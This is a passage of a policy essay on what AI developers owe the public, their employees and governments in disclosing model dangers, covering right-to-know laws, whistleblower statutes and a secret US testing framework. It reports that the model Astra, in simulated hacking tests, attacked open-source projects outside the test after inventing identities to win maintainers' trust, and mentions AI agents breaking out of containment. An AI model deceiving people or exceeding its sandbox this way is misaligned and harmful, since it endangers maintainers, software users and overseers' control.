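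Neither study shows that publicity caused the national decline. The law applied to the whole country at once, so there was no similar group of American factories outside it to compare with, and no comparable earlier figures show whether releases were already falling. Releases may also have fallen because Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990 and the EPA started a voluntary programme soon afterwards to reduce 17 of the chemicals. Companies whose share prices fell sharply may have had an unusually dirty year and would have improved anyway.

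Some of the reductions may not have been real. Companies report their own figures, which are often estimates. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton, 2006) compared these figures with readings from EPA air monitors and found that large reported drops in pollution did not always match the measured ones.

It is also unclear how much the neighbours noticed. Linda Bui and Christopher Mayer (2003) found almost no response in Massachusetts house prices. Ralph Mastromonaco (2015) later found that when an existing plant first appeared in the inventory, prices within about a mile fell by up to 11%. House prices are an imperfect test because a tenant who can't afford to move may still care a great deal about what the factory emits.

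Publication probably put some pressure on companies, partly through investors, but nobody knows how much of the decline it explains. The pressure depended on figures people could compare between factories and from year to year. System cards are much harder to compare. OpenAI cautions that most scores from its earlier cards are not directly comparable with Astra's, because it keeps changing its tests and graders. It often has good reason to change them, such as when models become too capable for a test to be useful. But an investor or journalist who wanted to know whether OpenAI's models were becoming safer would have to rely mainly on the comparisons OpenAI chose to make.

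### When the danger has no address

Under the 1986 Act, the affected community is easy to identify because a chemical leak starts at a particular place and reaches the people nearby. An AI model runs in data centres whose neighbours may be no more exposed to its attacks than anyone else. If everyone the model might harm counts as an affected community, the term means the public.

A better test is whether some people face a danger well above average because of something they do or depend on, such as living near a factory or being treated in a hospital that runs vulnerable software. They need not know each other or have an organisation. Without one, they will be harder for the developer to reach, but their claim is just as strong.

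Hospital patients pass this test, but a patient on a ventilator has far more to lose from a computer failure than one who comes in for an annual check-up. Few patients will know what software their hospital uses, so the hospital has to work out who is in danger. It can do for its patients roughly what the local committees do for a factory's neighbours, such as deciding in advance where to send emergency patients if its systems fail. To do that, it needs to know which systems are at risk and when, but not how to carry out the attack.

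The people who maintain widely used software are also an affected community, because an AI agent may target them personally. They usually appear in discussions of disclosure as the people who can repair a flaw. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulations of difficult hacking tests where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. According to the OpenAI card, Astra attacked open-source projects outside the test, sometimes after inventing identities and making honest contributions to win the developers' trust. The institute saw this kind of behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

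No real project was involved, and Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so nobody knows how often it would do this on a real one. Maintainers still have a strong reason to hear about it. Many are volunteers with no security department, and one who accepts a malicious change passes it on to everyone who installs the software. The finding gives them reason to be careful with a helpful stranger even after several good contributions. A maintainer who never uses OpenAI's products could easily miss the finding in a document about one of those products.

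Organisations other than the developer can also pass on news of risks. In *Preparing for Impact* (2026), Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, told technology organisations and security administrators on 4 September to prepare for changes in AI-driven attacks. A general alert like this helps people who already look after computer systems, but is much less useful to a nurse or a machine operator.

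Workers in targeted sectors are the hardest group to define. OpenAI plans for disasters that include an attack on industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure and a major intrusion into international financial systems. If an attacker took over the controls at a chemical plant, an operator there could be burned or poisoned, so she belongs to an affected community. A bank clerk also works in a targeted sector, but she may lose no more than a customer does if the payment system fails, so as far as this danger goes she belongs to the public. Employment in a sector is therefore too broad a test, and the company's public scenarios are no narrower. To know whether the danger concerned her, the plant operator would have to learn which kinds of control equipment the model could attack and whether her plant used them.

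## What are a developer's own employees owed?

An AI developer can easily tell its own staff about a danger, though it may have no easy way to reach outsiders such as the operator of a distant chemical plant. Employees have three interests in being told: the model may harm them at work, they may share the blame if it harms others, and they may be the only people able to warn those others. A company can satisfy one of these interests and neglect the rest, for instance by telling an engineer everything but forbidding her to repeat it.

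### Danger at work

American workers already have a right to know about some dangers to themselves, whether or not they suspect them. Under the Hazard Communication Standard, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted in 1983, employers must label hazardous chemicals and keep a safety data sheet for each one where workers can read it during their shift. Employers must also train workers at the start of the job and whenever they introduce a new hazard.

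The right depends on exposure, so the standard leaves out office staff who encounter hazardous chemicals only in rare, isolated instances. But if another firm's workers on the same site may be exposed to a chemical, the employer must give that firm access to the data sheets. As under the 1986 right-to-know Act, a manufacturer can keep a chemical's exact identity secret but must still disclose its health effects.

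AI developers could do something similar. In the hospital-software case, the developer's staff use the model weeks before any customer does. It sometimes acts outside its instructions, and it may have access to their files and passwords. A short notice could describe the tasks on which this happened, how often it happened, and what to watch for.

The chemical standard covers what a substance may do to the people who handle it, but it gives them no right to learn what customers will do with the finished product. An engineer who works on a model inside a secure test environment may be quite safe from it, so her complaint would have to be about the harm it could do to other people.

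### Taking responsibility for one's work

The participation argument from the comparison of moral grounds assumed that people are entitled to know when their work may contribute to serious harm. One reason for thinking so concerns responsibility:

1. A person can take responsibility for her work only if she knows roughly what it does to other people.
2. A company that hides a serious known risk of that work prevents her from knowing this.
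3. It thereby takes away her choice whether to continue, press for changes or leave.
4. People are entitled to that choice about their own work, unless there is a strong enough reason to deny it.
5. So, without such a reason, the company owes her information about the risk.

The engineer has reason to want to know about the danger to hospitals, even if ignorance would protect her from fair blame. People care about what they have done as well as whether others can blame them. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. We expect him to feel something that a bystander does not. The engineer would have a similar burden, but unlike the driver, she could have avoided it if her employer had told her about the danger.

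Another objection is that her choice doesn't affect anyone's safety, because the company would replace her if she left. That is often true, though less so for a specialist with rare skills. It may be a reason for her to stay and argue, but it doesn't entitle her employer to decide for her by keeping her ignorant.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project employed roughly 125,000 people at its height, and most of them did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women separated uranium for the bomb by turning dials to keep needles within a set range. Many learned what they had been doing only after the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

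This secrecy also endangered workers. In his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that staff at Oak Ridge handled enriched uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction, because they didn't understand the hazard. He went there with instructions to say that the Los Alamos laboratory could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff learned how the material behaved, and the army agreed. Feynman loved a good story and told this one decades later, but it shows how workers who don't know the purpose of their work can also be unaware of its danger to them.

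Those who did know could make choices. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition urging President Truman to hold back from using the bomb against Japan. The petition didn't stop the bombing. Many dial operators might gladly have carried on if they had known, but they never had the chance to decide.

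The government had an unusually strong reason for secrecy because it feared Germany would build a bomb first. The government may therefore have infringed the operators' claim without violating it, in Watson's terms. A company that wants to keep a release date has a much weaker reason for secrecy.

### A clerk, a researcher and a contractor

Suppose the developer in the hospital case employs a payroll clerk and a safety researcher. It also pays a contractor to write hacking exercises, which it uses to train the model.

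A clerk at an AI company helps keep it running but doesn't make its models more capable. She might still refuse to work for a company whose products endanger hospitals. To decide, she needs only a general account of the danger, like the one a good system card gives everyone. If the danger comes from a model that the company uses only internally, there may be no system card, in which case the company would have to tell her directly.

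A safety researcher who discovers a danger in a model knows what the model can do, but she may not know what her managers did with the result. If they release the model unchanged and leave her finding out of the published summary, her work helps persuade people that someone has checked the model and found it safe. To take responsibility for her findings, she needs to know how the company used them.

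The contractor works through an agency and may not know which company buys his exercises. But if the model learned to attack hospital software partly from those exercises, he contributed far more to the danger than the clerk did. On this ground he has a stronger claim to disclosure than she does, although his legal tie to the company is weaker. A developer that briefs all its employees and none of its contractors would wrongly leave him out while informing her.

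### Security inside the company

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people who know a secret. If each person independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking it before the hospitals are safe, the chance of a leak is about 1% when 10 people know and about 63% when 1,000 do.

A developer has a good case for restricting working attack code to a handful of people, because the code could let a criminal shut down a hospital. It has a much weaker case for hiding from everyone who trains the model the general finding that it can attack hospital software. That finding might prompt criminals to look for flaws in the software, but it wouldn't show them how to exploit any. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) draw a similar line for trade secrets in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*. They argue that a company's training techniques may well qualify, but a finding of substantial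 risk may not.

Sometimes even the general finding may be too sensitive to share for a few weeks. The company could still tell the engineers that it is withholding a serious finding about their model and say when it expects to share it. They could then at least ask for other work in the meantime.

Dividing up knowledge also makes problems harder to recognise. Wilson and colleagues describe whistleblowers at Boeing who had each seen safety hazards but did not know about one another, so none could describe the full problem. Dividing up knowledge also doesn't stop a well-placed spy. Klaus Fuchs, who passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, was one of the Los Alamos physicists who knew a great deal.

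### The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter

An engineer who knows about a danger but may not mention it outside the company can no longer claim ignorance, and can do little except stay or leave quietly. In 2024, some AI employees could not even leave freely. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Such agreements covered even criticism based on public facts, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

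In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. The group complained that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

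The signatories asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Publicity had already helped employees once, when OpenAI apologised and promised to remove its exit terms after the press reported them. But LawAI points out that the law on such terms did not change. American courts usually let adults sign away their rights, and even an agreement that a court might refuse to enforce can frighten people into silence.

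That July, OpenAI employees turned to securities law instead. In a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, they argued, among other things, that the company had misled investors by failing to meet its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues note the odd result that employees of an equally dangerous company that had made no commitments would have had no protection.

### Whom employees may tell

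California's laws matter most, because most frontier developers have their headquarters there. Labor Code section 1102.5 forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government or to an appropriate person inside the company. It protects clerks as well as researchers, but it doesn't cover reports of dangers that are legal. LawAI imagines a company releasing a model after its own tests show that the model is extremely effective at helping someone make bioweapons. If the release broke no law, section 1102.5 would not protect an employee who told the government.

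SB 53 partly fills this gap. It lets certain employees report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Developers cannot use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give an employee who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response, which is close to what the safety researcher needs.

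These protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors, according to LawAI. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The safety researcher qualifies, but the clerk and the contractor don't. An engineer who trains models and has no safety duties may not qualify either.

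SB 53 helps other employees indirectly. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee who discovers such a statement can report it under section 1102.5 as a breach of the law. But neither law covers every serious danger. LawAI gives the example of a model that gives terrorists expert guidance on building conventional explosives, which is not among the kinds of catastrophic risk SB 53 lists.

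A federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would protect more people and more kinds of report.

| | Labor Code section 1102.5 | SB 53 | Federal bill, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | A suspected breach of any law | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI |
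| People inside the company | Managers and staff able to deal with the problem | Managers, and covered employees able to deal with the problem | Managers and staff able to deal with the problem |
| Government | Any government or law enforcement agency | California's Attorney General or a federal authority | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
| Press and public | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

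An employee can still speak to the public, but at her own risk. No general law forbids her to say that AI is dangerous, but these statutes don't protect her from being fired for it. Publishing confidential test results may breach her contract, and if the results include trade secrets, the company can sue her and prosecutors may charge her. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret to report suspected lawbreaking, but only if they disclose it in confidence to an official or a lawyer.

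Federal labour law protects most non-supervisory employees who act together to improve their own working conditions, including by talking to the press. That could help staff who say a model endangers them at work, but it would be much harder to apply if the danger were to hospital patients.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive, which also covers contractors, protects people who go public about a breach of EU law if the authorities fail to act on a report or if there is an imminent danger to the public interest. The AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of its own rules. Wilson and colleagues would keep public disclosure of trade secrets illegal in the United States, since an employee can give evidence to regulators instead. That protects the company's secrets, but it leaves an American employee with no protected way to warn the patients if the regulator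 does nothing. The European approach seems better, provided the employee reveals the danger and not the method of attack.

### The federal bills

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that no House committee had yet met to amend and vote on the House version or a larger AI package that includes support for whistleblowers. If Congress passes none of these bills before its term ends on 3 January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

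The bill would also get complaints resolved faster. Wilson and colleagues report that OSHA took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett. Under the bill, an employee could generally go to court if the Secretary of Labor had not decided her complaint within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back and twice the pay she had lost.

Until then, employees depend largely on state law, which Congress could also weaken. Anthropic has shown lawmakers a draft bill that would override certain state laws, such as California's, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The three main frontier AI bills compared in December in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) would leave stronger state laws in place.

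### What informed employees have done

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He warned in a post on X that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. One researcher who still worked at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans.

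Coxon and Hubinger seem to have shared much the same fear, but one left and the other stayed. The signatories of the July statement asked for a change of policy without having to resign. The participation argument is meant to protect this kind of choice, and these examples give a company little reason to assume that all informed staff will resign.

The employees' fears may be wrong. Coxon was describing what his colleagues believed, and people who work closely with a technology can overestimate its power. The signatures also don't show what most AI employees think, because some of those who didn't sign may have disagreed and others may have feared for their jobs. Wilson and colleagues quote one anonymous AI employee who expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using official channels, but a few quotations can't show how common that worry is.

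It is also unclear whether Coxon resigned because of confidential knowledge. People outside the companies have voiced similar fears for years, so he might have resigned even if he had read only public documents. Measuring the effect of inside information would require comparing staff who had it with similar staff who did not.

The effect on politicians is also hard to isolate. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) attributes the pressure on Congress to Coxon's warning and to AI company leaders' calls for a slowdown, which came within days of each other. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Voters deciding between Coxon's view and Trump's had Coxon's opinion but not the test results that might have supported or undermined it. American law gives employees little protection if they publish such results.

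## Does a confidential report to government settle what is owed to citizens?

American law gives far more protection to an employee who reports a danger to a regulator than to one who tells a newspaper. A developer might hope for similar treatment if it reports a danger to a government office in confidence and tells nobody else. It would argue that it has told the public's own representative:

1. The developer owes citizens information about a danger.
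2. The government is the citizens' agent and can receive the information on their behalf.
3. Telling a person's agent counts as telling that person, whom lawyers call the *principal*.
4. So a developer that tells the government has given citizens the information it owed them.

People rely on this kind of reasoning all the time. If you sell a house and tell the buyer's solicitor about damp in the cellar, you have told the buyer. If the solicitor forgets to mention it, the buyer can complain about the solicitor but not about you.

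### Is the government the citizens' agent?

Citizens have at least two reasons to want to know about a danger. A model might harm them, and for that reason they mainly want somebody to remove the danger. They also vote, so they need to know enough to judge how officials deal with it. A confidential report that gets hospital software repaired helps patients a lot, but voters learn nothing from it. The argument that such a report is enough is therefore more plausible for duties based on exposure to risk than for duties based on self-government.

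The government is the citizens' agent in a loose sense, as when officials inspect restaurant kitchens so that diners don't have to. In law, though, an agent acts under the principal's control, and an ordinary citizen has almost no control over the official who receives a developer's report. She can't instruct or dismiss that official, though she can vote against the government every few years, along with millions of other people.

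The father in the overdose case may be a better comparison, because his daughter didn't choose him either. But he hears the bad news in her place because she is four. Most adults can understand that a model can attack hospitals, so the government needs another reason to hear it in their place.

### When telling an agent is not enough

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), a principal is generally treated as knowing what an agent knows if the fact matters to the agent's work for the principal. One exception covers agents whose interests are adverse to the principal's. If a buyer's solicitor takes a bribe to hide damp in a house, the buyer doesn't count as knowing about it.

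This exception is narrow. Under section 5.04, the agent must intend to act *solely* for its own purposes or another person's, and officials rarely do. A government that keeps quiet about a dangerous model may want to avoid embarrassment or protect an industry it has promoted, but it usually has some public-spirited reason too. Still, an official's mixed motives don't always protect the developer. Under section 5.02, notifying an agent doesn't count as notifying the principal if the person giving notice knows, or has reason to know, that the agent is acting adversely to the principal.

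Even honest officials can have a reason to keep a risk secret. The US National Security Agency (NSA) discovered a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it for its own hacking, reportedly for more than five years. It warned Microsoft after somebody stole the hacking tool, and Microsoft issued a repair in March 2017. That May, attackers used the stolen tool in WannaCry, a cyberattack that disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The hospitals had two months to install the repair, so the NSA doesn't bear all the blame, and it could say that its spying had protected the public. But anyone who had reported the flaw to the NSA a few years earlier to protect hospital patients would have told an agency with a strong reason to leave it unrepaired.

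Another exception in the Restatement fits confidential reports more closely. The law doesn't treat a principal as knowing a fact if the agent owes someone else a duty not to reveal it to the principal. A confidential report often creates this duty, because a statute or an agreement forbids the office to tell citizens what it has read. A developer that asked for the confidentiality is like a seller who tells the buyer's solicitor about damp in the house on condition that the solicitor never tells the buyer.

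A defender can reply that citizens may authorise an office to keep secrets from them. A politician makes such an arrangement when she puts her shares in a blind trust and asks not to know what the trustee buys. This reply could succeed, but only if citizens have meaningfully agreed to the arrangement, for instance through a law that their representatives passed in public.

### The drug maker and the doctor

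Under the *learned intermediary* rule, a drug maker can usually fulfil its duty to warn a patient by warning the prescribing doctor. Section 6(d) of the Restatement's volume on product liability requires the maker to give reasonable warnings to health-care providers who are in a position to reduce the risk. If the maker knows, or has reason to know, that those providers will not be in that position, it must warn the patient directly.

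In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man developed polio after taking polio vaccine at a mass clinic in Montana, a risk of roughly one in a million. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer had to make sure warnings reached people like him, because no doctor at the clinic had weighed the risk for each person. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a company that advertises its drug directly to patients can't rely in the usual way on the rule that warning doctors is enough. Most states haven't followed New Jersey, but its reasoning suits AI developers, who sell to millions of users without anybody prescribing the product.

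A government office could be a good intermediary if it can delay a release, get software repaired or warn hospitals. If it can only read the report and send comments, the reasoning behind section 6(d) favours warning the people at risk.

The comparison with doctors also has a limit that weakens the case for secrecy, because an official who has promised not to disclose the report can't warn citizens as a doctor would warn a patient. A doctor who learns about a drug's serious risks normally has to discuss them with the patient before treatment. Under the learned intermediary rule, the doctor gives the warning instead of the manufacturer, but the patient is still expected to get one.

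### Security, expertise and candour

Defenders of confidential reporting have better arguments than the one about agency, the most obvious being security. If a developer publishes how its model breaks into hospital computers, it teaches criminals to do the same. Officials also have reasons to keep their own tests secret. If they disclosed the questions, developers could train a model to pass, and a foreign government could learn which abilities American officials cannot detect.

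A commentary in Semafor defends part of the secrecy around the US testing framework on similar grounds. It says the framework is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on what is coming, which could help with both cyberattack and cyberdefence, and that any government would be expected to keep such things private. But it also notes that nobody uses secret methods to approve medicines or test the safety of cars.

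Officials may also understand the report better than the public would. They can combine it with intelligence about who has been trying to attack hospitals and ask the developer to repeat an experiment. A newspaper reader who learns that a model "can exploit flaws" can hardly tell whether this is a routine finding or an emergency.

Perhaps the most practical argument for confidentiality is that companies may write down and report less if they expect journalists and lawyers to read every word. Aviation offers some support. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers, who mostly avoid penalties for unintentional mistakes they report promptly. The system has received more than two million reports.

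The Trump administration has begun to use this argument for AI. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says officials at a meeting on 12 November 2026 considered how companies that run critical infrastructure could report attacks "without fear of legal consequences". Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian report of a Bloomberg story, describes broader relief. It says the task force urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones.

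These arguments justify less secrecy than developers might like. Security is usually a reason to withhold only the method of attack, as with a company's own staff. The aviation system protects the people who report and still publishes their reports, with names and identifying details removed. Anonymity is harder to preserve with frontier models, because so few companies build them that readers could often guess which one had the incident. A government could still give a developer legal protection for reporting promptly without promising that the public will never see the report.

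Being able to keep incidents private has not made companies prompt in telling the public about them either. CNA notes that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and other firms disclosed further incidents in which agents broke out, often weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The companies might have told officials much sooner, but the public has no way to check.

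### What the drug regulator knew about antidepressants

The argument from expertise depends on the assumption that people are well served if a competent regulator has the full facts. Medicine is an unusually good place to test this, because researchers have compared a regulator's files with what everyone else could read.

Companies must register the trials they intend to use for a drug's approval with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which analyses the results itself. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had worked at the FDA, and four colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, to what medical journals had published about the same trials.

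| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published with the same conclusion | Published as if favourable | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to the drug | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Unfavourable or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials favourable. A doctor who read only the journals would have found 51 trials, of which 48, or 94%, seemed favourable. The drugs' average advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the published articles and 0.31 in the FDA's reviews, so they looked about a third more effective in the journals.

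The results partly support the defenders of expertise. The FDA had the unfavourable trials when it made its decisions, and Turner and colleagues found that all 12 drugs beat a placebo. But the FDA was deciding whether companies could sell the drugs. A doctor has to decide whether a drug's benefits justify its side effects for a particular patient, so an inflated estimate of the benefits matters even if the drug works. Similarly, an AI regulator may correctly decide that a model is safe enough to release, but a hospital still needs the test results to decide whether to give the model access to its records.

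The FDA's reviews weren't strictly secret. Turner and colleagues found some on its website and requested others, so the study can't measure the effect of a legal ban on disclosure. But it shows that a regulator can have accurate information for years while the people who depend on it have a misleading version. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing studies or journals had rejected them. In a 2022 follow-up on four newer antidepressants, Turner and other colleagues found that reporting had improved, but about half of the unfavourable trials were still unpublished or published as favourable.

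### Judging officials

Suppose an AI regulator is as competent as the FDA and works only for the public. Citizens still have an objection, because they are supposed to judge the regulator:

1. In a democracy, citizens are entitled to judge how officials handle serious dangers.
2. They can't judge how officials handle a danger that they don't know exists.
3. If developers and officials both keep the danger secret, citizens don't know that it exists.
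4. So the secrecy denies citizens something they are entitled to, even if officials handle the danger well.

Citizens can judge how well a government handles frequent harms, such as road accidents, without seeing confidential reports, because a bad policy soon shows in the figures. Results are a poor guide to how well it handles rare catastrophes. If a regulator accepts a 2% chance of disaster every year, there is about an 82% chance that nothing will have gone wrong after ten years, in which case voters will think it has done an excellent job.

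The legal scholar David Pozen distinguishes deep from shallow secrets in *Deep Secrecy* (2010). A secret is shallow if outsiders know that officials are hiding something, such as the results of a test they have heard about, and deep if outsiders don't know there is anything to ask about. Citizens can campaign or sue over a shallow secret. A confidential report about a danger that nobody outside suspects is a deep secret, so it does much more damage to self-government than a shallow one.

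### Second-order publicity

The political theorist Dennis Thompson tries to reconcile secrecy with accountability in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Citizens can't hold officials to account for a policy they can't see, but some policies that citizens would support don't work if everyone can see them. Publishing later, or publishing only part, can ease the conflict, but somebody still has to decide how much to hide and for how long. Thompson argues that secrecy about a policy is justified only if this decision is itself open to public debate, a condition called *second-order publicity*.

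A city can announce that its police use unmarked cars without revealing which cars they are. Drivers can object to the practice and vote out the mayor who introduced it, and the police can still catch people speeding. A legislature could likewise debate in public which findings AI developers must report, who may read the reports and when the secrecy ends, without publishing any methods of attack.

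The state and European reporting laws largely satisfy the condition. A Californian may never see a particular incident report, but she can know that such reports exist. She can also read the provision exempting them from the public-records law and, if she dislikes it, ask her representative to repeal it.

A public rule can still mislead people if officials interpret it in secret. From 2006 a secret American court let the NSA collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under section 215 of the Patriot Act. Anyone could read section 215, but few would have guessed that it allowed this. The government had briefed the intelligence committees in Congress, so officials could say that the people's representatives knew. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders in June 2013, and two years later Congress ended the bulk collection. Congress's decision doesn't prove the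 programme was wrong, but voters could object to it only after the leak. Second-order publicity therefore has to cover both the wording of a secrecy rule and how officials interpret it.

Public approval of a secrecy rule can't replace every other safeguard. Voters might approve a clear rule that lets officials withhold dangerous details for 90 days and still be unable to tell whether officials use it to hide their mistakes, so someone outside the officials' own office needs to see some of what they withhold.

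### The White House testing framework

In the summer of 2026 the US government introduced a review of frontier models under rules it keeps secret. President Trump ordered the review publicly on 2 June, though its legal basis is in dispute. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", on terms that include nondisclosure. The director of the NSA uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are advanced enough to qualify.

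On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was finished but described none of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Semafor reported that the administration then briefed a handful of technology firms and told them it wouldn't publish the document. It added that firms left out of the briefing might decline to take part in the framework because they knew too little about it. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify, were mostly absent from the briefing.

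CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review, or even say whether a company had taken part. People know that OpenAI submitted Astra for review because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued them. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that courts can't review actions they can't identify. The group wants the framework's text, the names of the participants and the criteria for access to the models, but not the classified tests. More than two dozen groups from the left and right, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), also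 asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, which Semafor obtained, praised the administration's work on AI before saying that the framework "must be public".

The White House has replied that parts of the evaluation have to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. That is a reasonable defence of keeping the tests secret, but a weaker defence of keeping the rules secret. The complaint quotes an official as saying that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

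In September the government released 132 pages. The AI researcher and critic Marcus (2026) reproduces some of them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* and finds almost everything of interest blacked out. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October the government refused to release the main documents, despite an agreement it made with Protect Democracy in September.

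*White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a summary of the government's letter on the little-known site Bot Mutiny, reports that the 30 records run to 60 pages. One is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority. In the other 28, the government tells AI companies which trusted partners may use a model before its release. The government says it drew those names from confidential customer lists.

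The government cited a national security exemption, among others, for the framework itself. That exemption covers only properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Perhaps part of the document was classified all along, or officials classified it later. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

### Would a report under the framework be enough?

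Officials have more power to reduce the danger than the framework's voluntary label suggests. By its own terms, the June order authorises no mandatory licensing. But on 12 June, according to the complaint, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic suspend public access to two models worldwide within ninety minutes. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws. Officials with these powers are more like the prescribing doctor, who can reduce the danger to a patient, than the hospital's insurer.

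Citizens have less reason to be confident about the officials' interests. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) accuses the administration of using regulation to make companies compete for favours and of retaliating against AI companies that restricted how others could use their technology. Allen writes for the plaintiff, so his account isn't neutral. But the Associated Press reported in November (carried by HeadTopics as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*) that the White House had recently asked officials at CAISSI to report informally to one of its offices, and that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Some people quoted in the story thought this might bring the centre more money and influence, while critics feared that officials would soften their findings to please the industry. There is no published framework against which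 either group could test its view.

The June order gives the framework a little second-order publicity. Citizens know that a review exists, that it is voluntary and roughly how long it lasts, but not what companies promise, what officials look for or who gets early access. The framework is therefore a shallow secret, which is why Protect Democracy could sue over it. A danger that a company reports under the framework could still be a deep secret, one that citizens don't know exists.

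A citizen who thinks that officials mishandled a report also has little legal remedy, because the order expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A house buyer can sue a solicitor who forgets to mention damp, but a patient couldn't use the order to sue an office that filed a developer's warning and forgot it.

Later initiatives have added duties to report but little for the public to read. In October the President's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report incidents to the government, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December its members met the companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the President. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year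 and set minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. The milestones include no date for publishing the auditors' findings.

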